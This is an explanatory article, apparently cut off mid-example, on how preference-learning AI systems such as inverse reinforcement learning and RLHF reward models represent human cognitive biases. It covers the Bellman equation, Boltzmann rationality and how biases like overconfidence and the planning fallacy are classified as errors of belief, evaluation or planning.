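# How human cognitive biases are represented in models of human choice used by AI systems

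## The parts of a model of human choice

A model of human choice is a mathematical description of how a person's wants turn into actions. AI systems that learn what people want need such a model because they observe only behaviour, such as the route a driver took or which of two answers somebody preferred. To infer wants from behaviour, a designer has to assume something about how people choose. The usual assumption is that people do roughly what is best for them, apart from random errors. But people also have cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement or choice that lean in a predictable direction. If the choice model leaves out a bias, the system is liable to mistake the error for a want.

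*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student wanted to finish on time but underestimated how long the paper would take. A machine that interpreted the student's behavior literally would wrongly conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them.

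The planning fallacy is people's tendency to trust the plan for their own project while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The average best guess was 33.9 days. The students who finished took 55.5 days on average (four more had still not submitted two semesters later), and only 29.7% met their own best guess. Even their forecasts for the case where everything went as badly as possible averaged only 48.6 days. Students who predicted a longer wait did take longer, with a correlation of 0.77, but the errors were mostly in the same direction, which makes them a bias rather than noise. *Backward planning* reviews later work that found the same underestimation in personal and office tasks.

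### The Bellman equation

Dividing the student's decision into parts helps show where it went wrong. A *state* is everything about the situation that matters for the choice, here the pages written and the days left. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, such as write today or rest. The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state after each action. The *reward function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. A *policy* specifies what the person does in every state. Economists and machine-learning researchers developed this framework separately, and both now use it to infer preferences from behaviour (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement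 Learning*).

The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the parts together:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The equation defines the value V of being in state s as the score of the best available action a. Each state s′ that might come next contributes the reward r collected on the way there plus the discounted value of being there, and the action's score is the sum of these contributions, each weighted by its probability p. V appears on both sides because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that might follow it. A computer solves the equation by starting from any guess at V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the numbers settle. The score of a single action, assuming the best choices from then on, is called its *Q-value*, written Q(s, a).

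In an invented version of the student's choice, submitting on time is worth 10, a month of writing is worth −4, and not starting and missing the deadline are each worth 0. The student believes the chance of finishing on time is 90%, so, ignoring discounting, starting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, and the student starts. The true chance is 30%, which makes the expected value 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1. Both calculations use the same reward function but different transition models.

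Suppose an observer knows the true 30% and assumes that the student knows it too. To this observer, starting looks like a mistake unless on-time submission is worth more than 13.3 or the writing is less of a burden than it seems. So the observer revises the estimate of what the student wants, when a false belief actually explains the choice. The assumption that people know the true probabilities is widespread. Economists call it rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust note that it is implicit even in inference methods with no explicit transition model.

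### Noisy choice

Taken literally, the maximum in the equation describes somebody who never slips. A single odd choice would then rule out every reward function under which it was second best. Researchers therefore soften it. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

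The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Say tea is worth one unit more than coffee to somebody. At β = 0 they choose tea half the time, at β = 1 about 73% of the time, and at β = 3 about 95%. As β grows without limit they always choose tea. If the gap were two units, β = 1 would already give 88%, so under this rule the mistakes cluster where they cost little. Only the gap matters; adding a hundred to both drinks changes nothing. And since doubling every reward while halving β leaves all the probabilities as they were, a value of β means something only relative to the scale of the rewards. (Notation in the literature is a trap here: Rawat and Rust, like many economists, write β for the discount factor.)

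Economists attribute the randomness in the Boltzmann rule to the observer's ignorance. The person always picks the best option, but the observer cannot see some of what makes it best. If those hidden factors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Much of the machine-learning work instead treats the randomness as mistakes by the person. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the rule from a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average. Of all the choice patterns that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule assumes the least beyond it.

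None of these readings makes Boltzmann rationality a model of limited thinking. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action. Such a person would calculate every value correctly and err only when choosing an action.

The same rule sits inside the training of chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a *reward model* that predicts which output people prefer, and they then train the AI system to score well on it. With only two options, A and B, the Boltzmann rule reduces to

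P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)]))

which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it, with β left at 1, on people's judgements of one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots. They compared it to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players predicts who will win. Jeon and colleagues made the kinship with demonstrations explicit. A rater chooses from two options on a screen, while somebody who demonstrates a task chooses, implicitly, from everything they could have done. The formula is the same and only the list of options changes.

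It remains the standard form for language models, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the usual training loss as maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model. A reward model is therefore a fitted model of human choice that includes a theory of human error, whether or not its developers think of it that way.

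In 2017, Christiano and colleagues modeled rater error fairly explicitly. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes however obvious the answer is. This caps the predicted probability that a rater prefers either clip at 95%. They also left out discounting, which amounts to assuming that raters do not care when rewards occur within a clip.

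### From choices back to wants

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) runs the choice model backwards, from observed behaviour to a reward function. The cleanest version is Bayesian. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe it as inverting a model of planning: start with a *prior*, a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and use the choice model to work out the *likelihood*, meaning how probable the observed choices would be under each reward function. Bayes' theorem combines them into a *posterior*:

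P(r | choices) = P(choices | r) × P(r) / P(choices)

In a simple version of the tea drinker example, the observer considers only two hypotheses: tea is better by one unit, or coffee is. Each starts at 50%, and β is 1. Each cup of tea the drinker chooses multiplies the odds that tea is better by e, about 2.7, so the probability rises to 73% after one cup and 95% after three.

Many large applications estimate only the single best-fitting reward function instead of a full posterior. For example, what Rawat and Rust believe to be the largest published real-world use of IRL learned the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) argue for estimating the whole posterior because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, however much of it is observed, and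 because data are limited in practice. A system that represents this uncertainty can act cautiously or request another demonstration where it would help most. Computation has been the obstacle, because older methods had to solve the planning problem again for many candidate reward functions. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by inferring Q-values first and calculating the rewards from them. Theirs is the first Bayesian IRL method shown to learn from raw pixels.

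Better computation does not correct a wrong likelihood, though. Neither does lowering β, which treats bias as noise and only delays the wrong conclusion. Evans and colleagues give the example of somebody who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose we model this smoker like the tea drinker, with a β of 1 and the same two hypotheses: smoking is better by one unit, or not smoking is. After ten days of smoking, the odds that this person prefers to smoke are about 22,000 to 1. With a β of 0.1, the odds after ten days are only 2.7 to 1, but after a hundred days they are again about 22,000 to 1.

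This happens because the likelihood treats each choice as an independent draw given the person's values, so random errors go in both directions and average out as the data grow. A bias pushes choices in the same direction every time, and the model treats each repetition as more evidence that the person wants what they chose. Such a model may still predict the smoker's next day very well, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

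A noisy-rational model also gives no way to tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later still, because noise has no direction. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses simulated people to make the general point that once a bias is present, no positive β describes the person correctly. Fitting β to the data helped in some cases, but for optimism it did about as well as leaving β at its default. RLHF has the same problem. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) observes that a fixed β treats every departure from the rater's real preferences as uniform noise.

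Adding a bias to the model helps only if it is the right one. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that wrongly attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for immediate pleasures. It would infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

### Biases as changes to the equation

A model of human choice needs a *planner*, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns a reward function into actions. The model must restrict what the planner can be, because if any procedure is allowed, no amount of behaviour can separate the planner from the rewards. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) specify planners systematically by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time, with a parameter for each change that sets the strength of the bias.

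| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Replace it with the Boltzmann rule, dial β | Random slips, rarer when they cost more |
| The transition model | Raise each probability to the power n and rescale | Illusion of control: above n = 1, likely outcomes seem nearly certain |
| The transition model | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if negative |
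| The reward | Flatten large amounts and multiply losses by c | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
| The sum of present and future reward | Put a maximum in its place | Judging an experience by its peak and ignoring how long it lasted |
| The discount | Lower γ, stop looking after h steps, or discount steeply at first and gently later | Short-sightedness, or plans that reverse as the moment nears |

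The student fits best with the optimists. In the earlier example with invented numbers, finishing on time is worth 10 more than missing the deadline, so an ω of about 0.3 is enough to turn a true 30% chance into a believed 90%. Under this formula, the believed probabilities depend on how much the person cares about the outcome, so an observer has to infer beliefs and rewards together.

The row a bias is placed in affects what an assistant does. If the student's error is placed in the transition model, a helpful assistant mentions that papers like the student's tend to take longer than two weeks. If the same month of work is attributed to the reward, the assistant concludes that nothing is wrong and doesn't intervene. Later research has kept the scheme. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also represents biases as departures from the Bellman equation,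 including a false picture of how the world responds to actions and a discount factor that is too low.

Not every known bias will probably fit this scheme so easily. Chan and colleagues built it for simulated people, whose true rewards the experimenter knows, and they note that real people show a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered. Shah and colleagues considered the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge events more likely when they come to mind easily. Because it depends so heavily on context, they saw no obvious way to apply it to their navigation task, so they used simpler substitutes, an overconfident planner and an underconfident one.

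## Sorting biases into errors of belief and errors of evaluation

Changing the Bellman equation one term at a time shows where a bias could enter a choice, but changing any one of several terms can usually explain the same behaviour. The student could have missed the deadline because of a wrong forecast or because they overvalued a comfortable evening. Behavioural economists have argued for decades over how to tell such explanations apart, and they developed most of the useful tools for doing so.

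### The economists' classes

In *Psychology and Economics*, DellaVigna (2009) starts from a model much like the Bellman one, with utility in place of reward, and sorts departures from it into three classes. Non-standard preferences change the utility or the discounting. For example, people may discount the near future too steeply, judge results against a reference point such as the price they paid, or care about what other people get. Non-standard beliefs replace the true probabilities with wrong ones. In non-standard decision-making, utility and beliefs stay the same, but people may use a shortcut instead of solving the whole problem.

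A departure from the standard model need not be an error. Under this scheme, someone who gives to charity has non-standard preferences, because the standard model assumes that people care only about their own payoffs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining its economics prize for Richard Thaler, likewise listed social preferences alongside cognitive limitations and self-control problems. Presumably nobody wants an assistant that treats generosity as a fault to correct, so a non-standard preference should count as an error of evaluation only if the person would disown it on reflection.

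*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a decision into stages, a division closer to the terms used here. A person works out the options and their consequences, judges which consequences are best, and then finds the option that produces them. A mistake about the options or their consequences is a "characterization failure", roughly an error of belief. Pursuing the wrong objective is a "judgment failure", an error of evaluation. Failing to find the option that best meets one's own objective is an "optimization failure", a planning error.

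Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anybody could prove a judgment failure. For example, a critic might claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they put too little weight on their health. The critic could show that drinkers never think about their health, underestimate the risks, or misunderstand what those risks mean for the length and quality of their lives, but these are all failures to grasp the consequences. If somebody grasps every consequence and still prefers the drink, the critic has no facts left to cite. On this view, evidence can show that a belief is wrong, but a bias can be classed as an error of evaluation only by ruling out errors of belief or by taking the person's own word for it.

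### Mistakes that behaviour can reveal

The gambler's fallacy is a clear example of an error of belief. *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies* (Rabin and Vayanos, 2010) defines it as "the mistaken belief that random sequences should exhibit systematic reversals", such as the belief that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, show how to detect a false belief from choices alone. In their example, a person bets on the flip of a fair coin. A correct bet on tails wins $1 with probability 0.45, and a correct bet on heads wins $1 with probability 0.55. Betting on tails makes sense only if the person thinks tails has more than a 55% chance. So someone who bets on tails after six heads reveals a false belief, provided they want the dollar and don't care how the coin lands. The alternative explanation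 is that they like betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails, but have no preference before the first flip. Kőszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky" and favor the false-belief explanation.

Choices that look senseless can reveal a person's preferences once an observer knows about the person's false belief. In Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, a person who has just seen a coin land heads three times chooses between two gambles on the next flip. One pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and the other pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. The person takes the smaller gamble, and does the same after three tails when heads and tails are swapped in the gambles. An observer who assumes correct beliefs would conclude that the person is giving up fruit for nothing. If the observer knows about the gambler's fallacy, they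 can infer that the person expects the streak to end, chose the gamble that pays oranges in that case, and so prefers oranges to apples.

DellaVigna writes the fallacy into a choice model by assuming that the person imagines each result as a ball drawn from a small urn and not put back. If the urn holds five balls marked "up" and five marked "down", then after two ups the person believes the chance of another is 3/8, when it is still 1/2. In the terms of the previous section, the person's transition model makes each result depend on earlier ones, when the real results are independent.

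Picturing the same urn can lead to the opposite error when the person doesn't know the odds. Suppose a good fund manager has a 70% chance of an up year, a bad one has a 30% chance, and the two are equally common. After three up years, Bayes' theorem gives a 92.7% chance that the manager is good. Someone picturing a ten-ball urn arrives at 97.2%, because they underestimate a bad manager's chance of three up years in a row. An observer therefore can't identify the belief just from whether people bet with streaks or against them.

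The gambler's fallacy also occurs outside the laboratory. In a New Jersey lottery whose winners share the pot, numbers that had won a week or two earlier paid 33% more than average, because players avoided them. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that loan officers were more likely to reject an application after approving the previous one. In some versions of the experiment, this tendency caused errors in up to 9% of their decisions.

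Even this classification is not clear-cut. Dorst, in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, argues that a perfectly rational person who is unsure how a process works may also expect streaks to end. Suppose they give a 50% chance that results are independent, 30% that the process tends to switch (so that a repeat has a 40% chance) and 20% that it tends to stick (so that a repeat has a 60% chance). Their overall probability of a repeat is then 49%. This defence doesn't apply to someone who knows that a coin is fair, but it might apply to a loan officer, who never learns exactly how the applications were ordered.

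### Four tests

Few biases come with a coin whose odds everybody knows. For the others, four questions help.

Comparing people's stated forecasts with what they go on to do can reveal an error of belief. DellaVigna describes American gym members on a monthly contract who went 4.4 times a month and so paid $17 a visit, when they could have paid $10 at the door. They may have overestimated how often they would go, or they may have known themselves well and bought the contract to push themselves to go, since it made each extra visit free. Either explanation fits the purchase, but only the first implies that their forecasts were too high, and surveys of expected attendance favoured it.

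Google's internal prediction markets gave a similar result with money at stake. Contracts that paid a dollar if something good happened to Google traded at 45.6 cents and paid 19.9 cents on average, while contracts unrelated to Google were priced about right. Kőszegi and Rabin warn that bets are a poor guide to beliefs when people already have a stake in the outcome, because people may value money more in bad times. But that should have made bets on good news less attractive to Google's employees, so their true overconfidence may have been larger.

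*Does correct information change the choice?* In a field experiment that DellaVigna reports, a grocery store added the after-tax price to some of its price tags, and sales of those items fell by 8.8%. The tax was 7.375%. Based on shoppers' usual response to prices, a visible price rise of that size would cut sales by about 11.7%, so shoppers had been ignoring roughly three-quarters of the tax before the new tags.

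That doesn't prove they were wrong about the tax. A shopper can know the rate and still leave it out of the sum, which would be a planning error. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask shoppers what the tax is. Bernheim and colleagues add that the information test can mislead in both directions. People may respond to an irrelevant fact because they guess that the experimenter wants them to use it, and they may not respond to a relevant one because they had already allowed for it.

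If a bias persists when nothing is uncertain, neither false probabilities nor a distaste for risk can fully explain it. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, compared lotteries with riskless "mirrors". The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is 10% of $25, paid for certain. People misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries, and Oprea takes this as evidence that many apparent attitudes to risk are mistakes in handling complexity. Banki and colleagues (2025), in a comment of the same title, attributed the similarity to the 75% of participants who got comprehension questions wrong. Oprea contests their reanalysis.

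Bernheim and colleagues ran their own version, in which people chose between a plain sum of money and an alternative that was either a lottery or a fixed amount written as a formula. The plain sum was the better deal half the time, so someone who only counted money would have taken it in 50% of cases. People took it in 76% of cases when the alternative was risky and in 64% when it wasn't. But when the researchers made the absence of risk obvious, or set aside people who had misread the task, the tendency to take the plain sum shrank sharply in the riskless choices and persisted in the risky ones. Some of the tendency in the riskless choices had therefore come from people who thought they were still looking at a lottery.

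One test of whether a choice is a mistake is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people whether they wanted certain rules to choose for them. One rule was that if you pick A over B and B over C, you also pick A over C. About 85% accepted each rule, while only about 10% accepted its opposite, so they weren't just agreeing with everything. The same people then broke the rules in their own choices between lotteries. When shown the conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

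The 37% casts doubt on the hope that reflection will settle matters. Even for the most popular rule, which was never to take a lottery that offers a worse chance at every level of prize, people left almost half of their violations unrevised. Some may have been tired, since in one version of the experiment people left 33% of conflicts unrevised at their first opportunity and 65% at their last. Others may not have followed the explanation. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments of this kind and notes that all the methods so far involve some "education" or "preaching". People who have just had a lesson in decision theory may endorse a choice because the lesson recommended it.

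### Planning errors

A person with sound beliefs and values can still make errors. A shopper may know the tax but forget to add it, and a traveller may know when the flight leaves and how long the drive takes but not allow time for parking. In the Bellman equation, the person makes such errors in the calculation, by leaving an option out of the maximum, omitting a consequence from the sum, or stopping looking ahead too soon.

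Planning errors are hard to catch because the person can answer every factual question correctly. In riskless tasks run by Bernheim and colleagues, many participants first filled in a table of what each option would pay. About a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly and then picked the smaller amount. Bernheim and colleagues suspect that some of them distrusted their own arithmetic and took the option that required none. If so, even this example involves some doubt about the facts, and planning errors can't be sharply separated from errors of belief.

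Bernheim and colleagues also avoid calling such choices mistakes, since a shortcut may be worth taking if working out the best answer takes more effort than it is worth. They call the choice "improvable", meaning that someone with the same information and goals but better means of calculation would choose differently. An AI assistant may well have those better means, so it could improve on a shortcut that was sensible for the person to take.

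### The biases by class

Two errors of belief in the table below need a little explanation. *Base-rate neglect* means giving too little weight to how common something is in general. Suppose one person in a hundred has an illness, and a test detects every case but also flags 10% of healthy people. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill and test positive, and so do 990 who are healthy, so a positive result means about a 9% chance of illness. Somebody who thinks only about the test's accuracy will say something like 90%. A modeller can write this as

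odds after the test = (odds before the test)^α × strength of the evidence

where the odds before the test are 1 to 99 and the evidence has a strength of 10, because a positive result is ten times as likely for somebody who is ill. Setting α to 1 gives the correct 9%. Setting it to 0, which ignores the base rate altogether, gives 91%.

The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a combination more probable than one of its parts, such as thinking a neighbour is more likely to be a librarian who writes poetry than to be a librarian. No transition model can reproduce this, because no consistent set of probabilities makes A and B together more likely than A. The modeller has to let the belief depend on the question's wording. The wording may also explain part of the effect, if people take "a librarian" to mean "a librarian who doesn't write poetry".

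| Bias | Class | What it alters in the choice model | How firm the class is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence: rating one's own ability or knowledge too highly | Belief | Transition model, for outcomes that depend on the person | Firm where somebody can check the outcome |
| Planning fallacy | Belief | Transition model: progress per day | Firm: forecasts and finishing dates are both observable |
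| Optimism | Belief | Transition model, tilted towards good outcomes | Fairly firm, though hope and forecast are hard to separate |
| Base-rate neglect | Belief | The rule for updating beliefs | Firm where the base rate is known |
| Conjunction fallacy | Belief | Beliefs that depend on the wording | Firm in logic; some cases may be misreadings |
| Gambler's fallacy | Belief | Transition model, with a false memory of past results | Firm for coins and lotteries, less so for unfamiliar processes |
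| Availability: judging by what comes easily to mind | Belief | Transition model, depending on what the person recalls | Fairly firm, but hard to write down |
| Projection bias: expecting future tastes to resemble present ones | Belief | The person's forecast of their own reward function | Fairly firm; self-control problems can look the same |
| Loss aversion: weighing losses more than equal gains | Evaluation or real preference | Reward, measured from a reference point | Disputed |
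| Present bias: overweighting what happens now | Evaluation | Discount factor | Depends on whether the earlier or the later wish counts |
| Scope insensitivity: caring little about how large an amount is | Evaluation | Reward, flattened for large amounts | Moderate; people may fail to picture the amounts |
| Duration neglect: ignoring how long an experience lasts | Evaluation | The sum of rewards over time | Moderate; a memory error would make it a belief error |
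| Limited attention | Planning | Terms missing from the calculation | Fairly firm once false beliefs are ruled out |
| Framing | Mixed | Reference point, or which options the person combines | Weak |
| Sunk cost | Mixed | A penalty for giving up that grows with past spending | Weak |
| Anchoring: drifting towards a number seen beforehand | Belief or evaluation | Depends on whether the person is estimating or valuing | Weak |

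The belief errors have the firmest classifications, mainly because there are facts to compare them with.

### Cases where the tests disagree

Framing means that people's choices change when the same options are worded or grouped differently. DellaVigna reports an experiment in which 53 people made two choices for real money. In one, they could take a sure gain of £2.40 or a 25% chance of £10. In the other, they could accept a sure loss of £7.50 or a 75% chance of losing £10. Twenty-eight percent took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is 10p better either way. When the experimenters showed 45 other people the combined results, nobody picked the worse pair.

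The participants were given all the probabilities, so the forecast test detects no error. Showing them the combined results removed the error without adding any information, which suggests a planning failure in which people hadn't added the two choices together. But DellaVigna, who classifies framing as part of decision-making, explains the choices partly by a reference point. People will gamble to escape a loss when they wouldn't gamble for a gain, which is a matter of evaluation. The error seems to require both the failure to combine the choices and this difference in how people evaluate losses and gains.

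The answer is clear on reflection here only because one pair is worse in every case. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their answers conflicted and let them reconsider. The revised answers fitted all but one of the standard axioms better. The exception concerned a counterfactual reference point, so people may want to keep at least some reference-point effects.

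Sunk cost bias is harder to classify. It means carrying on with something because of money or effort that can't be recovered. A concertgoer who has paid £60 for a ticket and feels ill on the night might go because they paid, though they would stay at home if the ticket had been a gift. They expect a miserable evening and have one, so their forecast was right. They already know the £60 is gone, so reminding them doesn't change their decision. The pattern doesn't depend on uncertainty either. On reflection, some people might call the decision silly, while others might say that they hate waste, or that they would never finish anything if they let themselves skip things they had paid for.

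A modeller would write both people the same way, by subtracting some multiple κ of the money spent from the reward for staying at home. If rewards are in pounds and κ is 0.5, staying at home costs an extra £30. The formula predicts what both will do and leaves open whether κ is part of what they want. Kőszegi and Rabin's method for the coin doesn't settle it either. That method worked because nobody would credit a taste for tails after heads, whereas a dislike of waste is an ordinary taste. (Some cases that people call sunk cost are simpler. A manager who keeps funding a failing project because they expect it to recover has a belief that somebody can check.)

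In a hard case from Kőszegi and Rabin, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic and prefers to, but asks for one during labour. Her forecast was wrong, so she made some error of belief. If the cause is projection bias, she couldn't appreciate the pain until she felt it, and a helper should respect her later choice. If the cause is a lack of self-control, she still wants the birth she planned but can't hold to it, and her earlier choice is the better guide. Asking her to reflect doesn't settle which choice to follow, because her answer may depend on whether she is asked before or during labour.

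### What the class means for an assistant

An assistant that finds an error of belief can supply the missing fact and leave the decision to the person. For a planning error, it can do the calculation, as the experimenters did when they combined the two gambles. It should comply with a real preference, even if its designers find that preference odd. An apparent error of evaluation is harder to handle, because correcting it requires someone to choose whose standard to apply. That standard could be the person's current view, their view after a lesson in decision theory, or the view of an economist who thinks that losses and gains should count equally.

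How an assistant should help someone with a gym contract can depend heavily on how it classifies their choice. If the member overestimated how often they would go, a useful assistant tells them that they are paying $17 a visit and could pay $10. If they bought the contract to push themselves to exercise, canceling it to save money removes the push they paid for. If they just like belonging to a gym, they need no help.

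Bernheim and colleagues argue that, when the aim is to overrule people, wrongly flagging a sound choice is worse than missing a bad one. But never flagging a choice means assuming that every choice is correct, which Kőszegi and Rabin point out is a strong assumption that choices alone cannot confirm. When it is unclear whether an error is one of belief or evaluation, giving the person information is usually safer, because it leaves the decision to them. A member who sees the $17 figure and renews anyway gives the assistant some evidence, though not proof, that the forecast wasn't the reason for renewing.

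## Overconfidence and other errors of belief

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three errors of belief, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates. Each changes a choice model differently. *Overestimation* means overrating your own past or future performance. *Overplacement* means ranking yourself too high against other people. *Overprecision* means being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. For example, when researchers ask for ranges that people are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges typically contain it less than half the time.

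Overestimation belongs in the transition model, where it raises the probability that the person assigns to their own actions succeeding. The student with the late paper made this error.

Overplacement matters when the reward depends on beating others, because the transition model then has to include the rivals. It has no effect on someone acting alone. A runner may know her own time exactly and still enter a race she will lose, because she thinks the other runners are slower than they are. The error can also go the other way. Collins's *Overconfidence* describes too few people entering markets that looked difficult.

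Overprecision narrows the spread of a person's forecast without changing its average. Suppose the drive to an airport takes 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and a traveller wants a 95% chance of arriving on time. If travel times follow a bell curve, the traveller should allow 56 minutes. A traveller who thinks the standard deviation is 5 minutes allows only 48, and is late about one time in five. An observer who assumes this traveller's beliefs are accurate would conclude that the traveller cares little about missing flights.

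### Overconfidence depends on the task

Moore and Healy measured all three errors in the same people. Eighty-two participants each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, of which six were easy, six medium and six hard. Before and after each quiz, they assigned a probability to every possible score, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and they earned more for accurate forecasts. The table gives the averages after participants had taken a quiz but before they saw the answers. Overplacement here is the lead participants thought they had over the other participant, minus their real lead.

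| Quiz | Real score | Believed score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores but underestimated how well they had done relative to others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Across 18 quizzes, overestimation (of one's own score) and overplacement (of one's standing relative to others) had a correlation of −0.64, so a choice model with a single "overconfidence" parameter that raised both would usually get one of them wrong.

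Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. On average, participants were 90.5% confident in ranges that contained the real score 73.1% of the time. Before the quiz, when participants knew least, their ranges contained it only 55.1% of the time.

Moore and Healy explain the first two errors without assuming that people want to think well of themselves. People begin by expecting a certain score, here about 5.4. After a hard quiz they have a rough sense of how badly they did, but they know it is unreliable, so they guess a score between that and their earlier expectation. Giving 17% of the weight to the earlier expectation and 83% to the real score produces the average guess of 1.50. People know even less about how the other participant did, so they lower their guess for that person by less and conclude that the other person did better. After an easy quiz, the pattern is reversed.

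If this is right, a modeller should represent the error as a pull towards what the person expected beforehand, stronger when the person has little to go on, rather than as a fixed amount added to everybody's estimate of their chances. That fits the finding that people tend to overestimate how long short tasks will take, which is hard to reconcile with the planning fallacy. Practice may not remove the error. Participants received full feedback after every quiz, but their estimates of their own scores did not steadily improve over the 18 rounds.

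The explanation doesn't cover overprecision, as Moore and Healy acknowledge. Under it, some overconfidence seems fairly reasonable, because people are combining uncertain evidence with what they already expected. But an observer trying to infer what people want has as much trouble with reasonable false beliefs as with foolish ones.

### Three ways to write the error

Chan and colleagues model the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their influence over chance events, by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling:

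Pₙ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σₛ″ P(s″ | s, a)ⁿ

With two possible outcomes, this raises the odds to the power n. An 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1, so n = 2 changes the odds to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. The probabilities move closer together when n is below 1, and every possible outcome seems equally likely when n is 0.

Despite its name, this formula is closer to overprecision than to overestimation. It raises the believed probability of whichever outcome was already more likely, good or bad. At n = 2, a 30% chance of success is believed to be 16%. No positive n could lead the student, whose real chance of finishing on time is 30%, to believe it is 90%.

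The formula for optimism can do that, because it takes account of which outcomes the person would like:

P_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)])

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The bracket is the value of ending up in s′. With two outcomes, the formula multiplies the odds of the better one by exp(ω × the difference in value), so a positive ω leads to overestimating the probability of the better outcome.

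This kind of optimist therefore thinks a failure is less likely the worse it would be. That may fit some kinds of wishful thinking, but Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated their risk of getting cancer, being injured in a terrorist attack or dying within the year. This kind of optimist would underestimate all three risks.

Shah and colleagues simulate an overconfident demonstrator who overrates the likeliest next state. Their demonstrators cross a grid where each move has some chance of slipping sideways. The overconfident one takes the shortest route past squares with large penalties, while an underconfident one makes a long detour around penalties it would probably never have hit. A simple way to write the overconfident version is to move a fraction k of the remaining probability to the likeliest state:

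P′(s*) = P(s*) + k[1 − P(s*)]

where s* is the likeliest next state, and every other probability shrinks by the factor 1 − k. At k = 0.75, an 80% chance becomes 95%. Raising probabilities to the power 2.1 has almost the same effect at 80%, but the two formulas diverge when the outcomes are nearly even. A 51% chance becomes 88% under the fraction formula and only about 52% under the power formula. So observing someone in one situation may not show how they will misjudge another.

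### What a risky choice reveals

Suppose a short path pays 10 with probability 0.8 and costs c otherwise, while a safe path pays 7 for certain. An observer knows everything except c, and sees somebody take the short path. If the person knows the odds and maximises expected reward, then

0.8 × 10 − 0.2c > 7, so c < 5.

Now suppose the person believes that the chance of success is 0.95. The same choice implies

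0.95 × 10 − 0.05c > 7, so c < 50.

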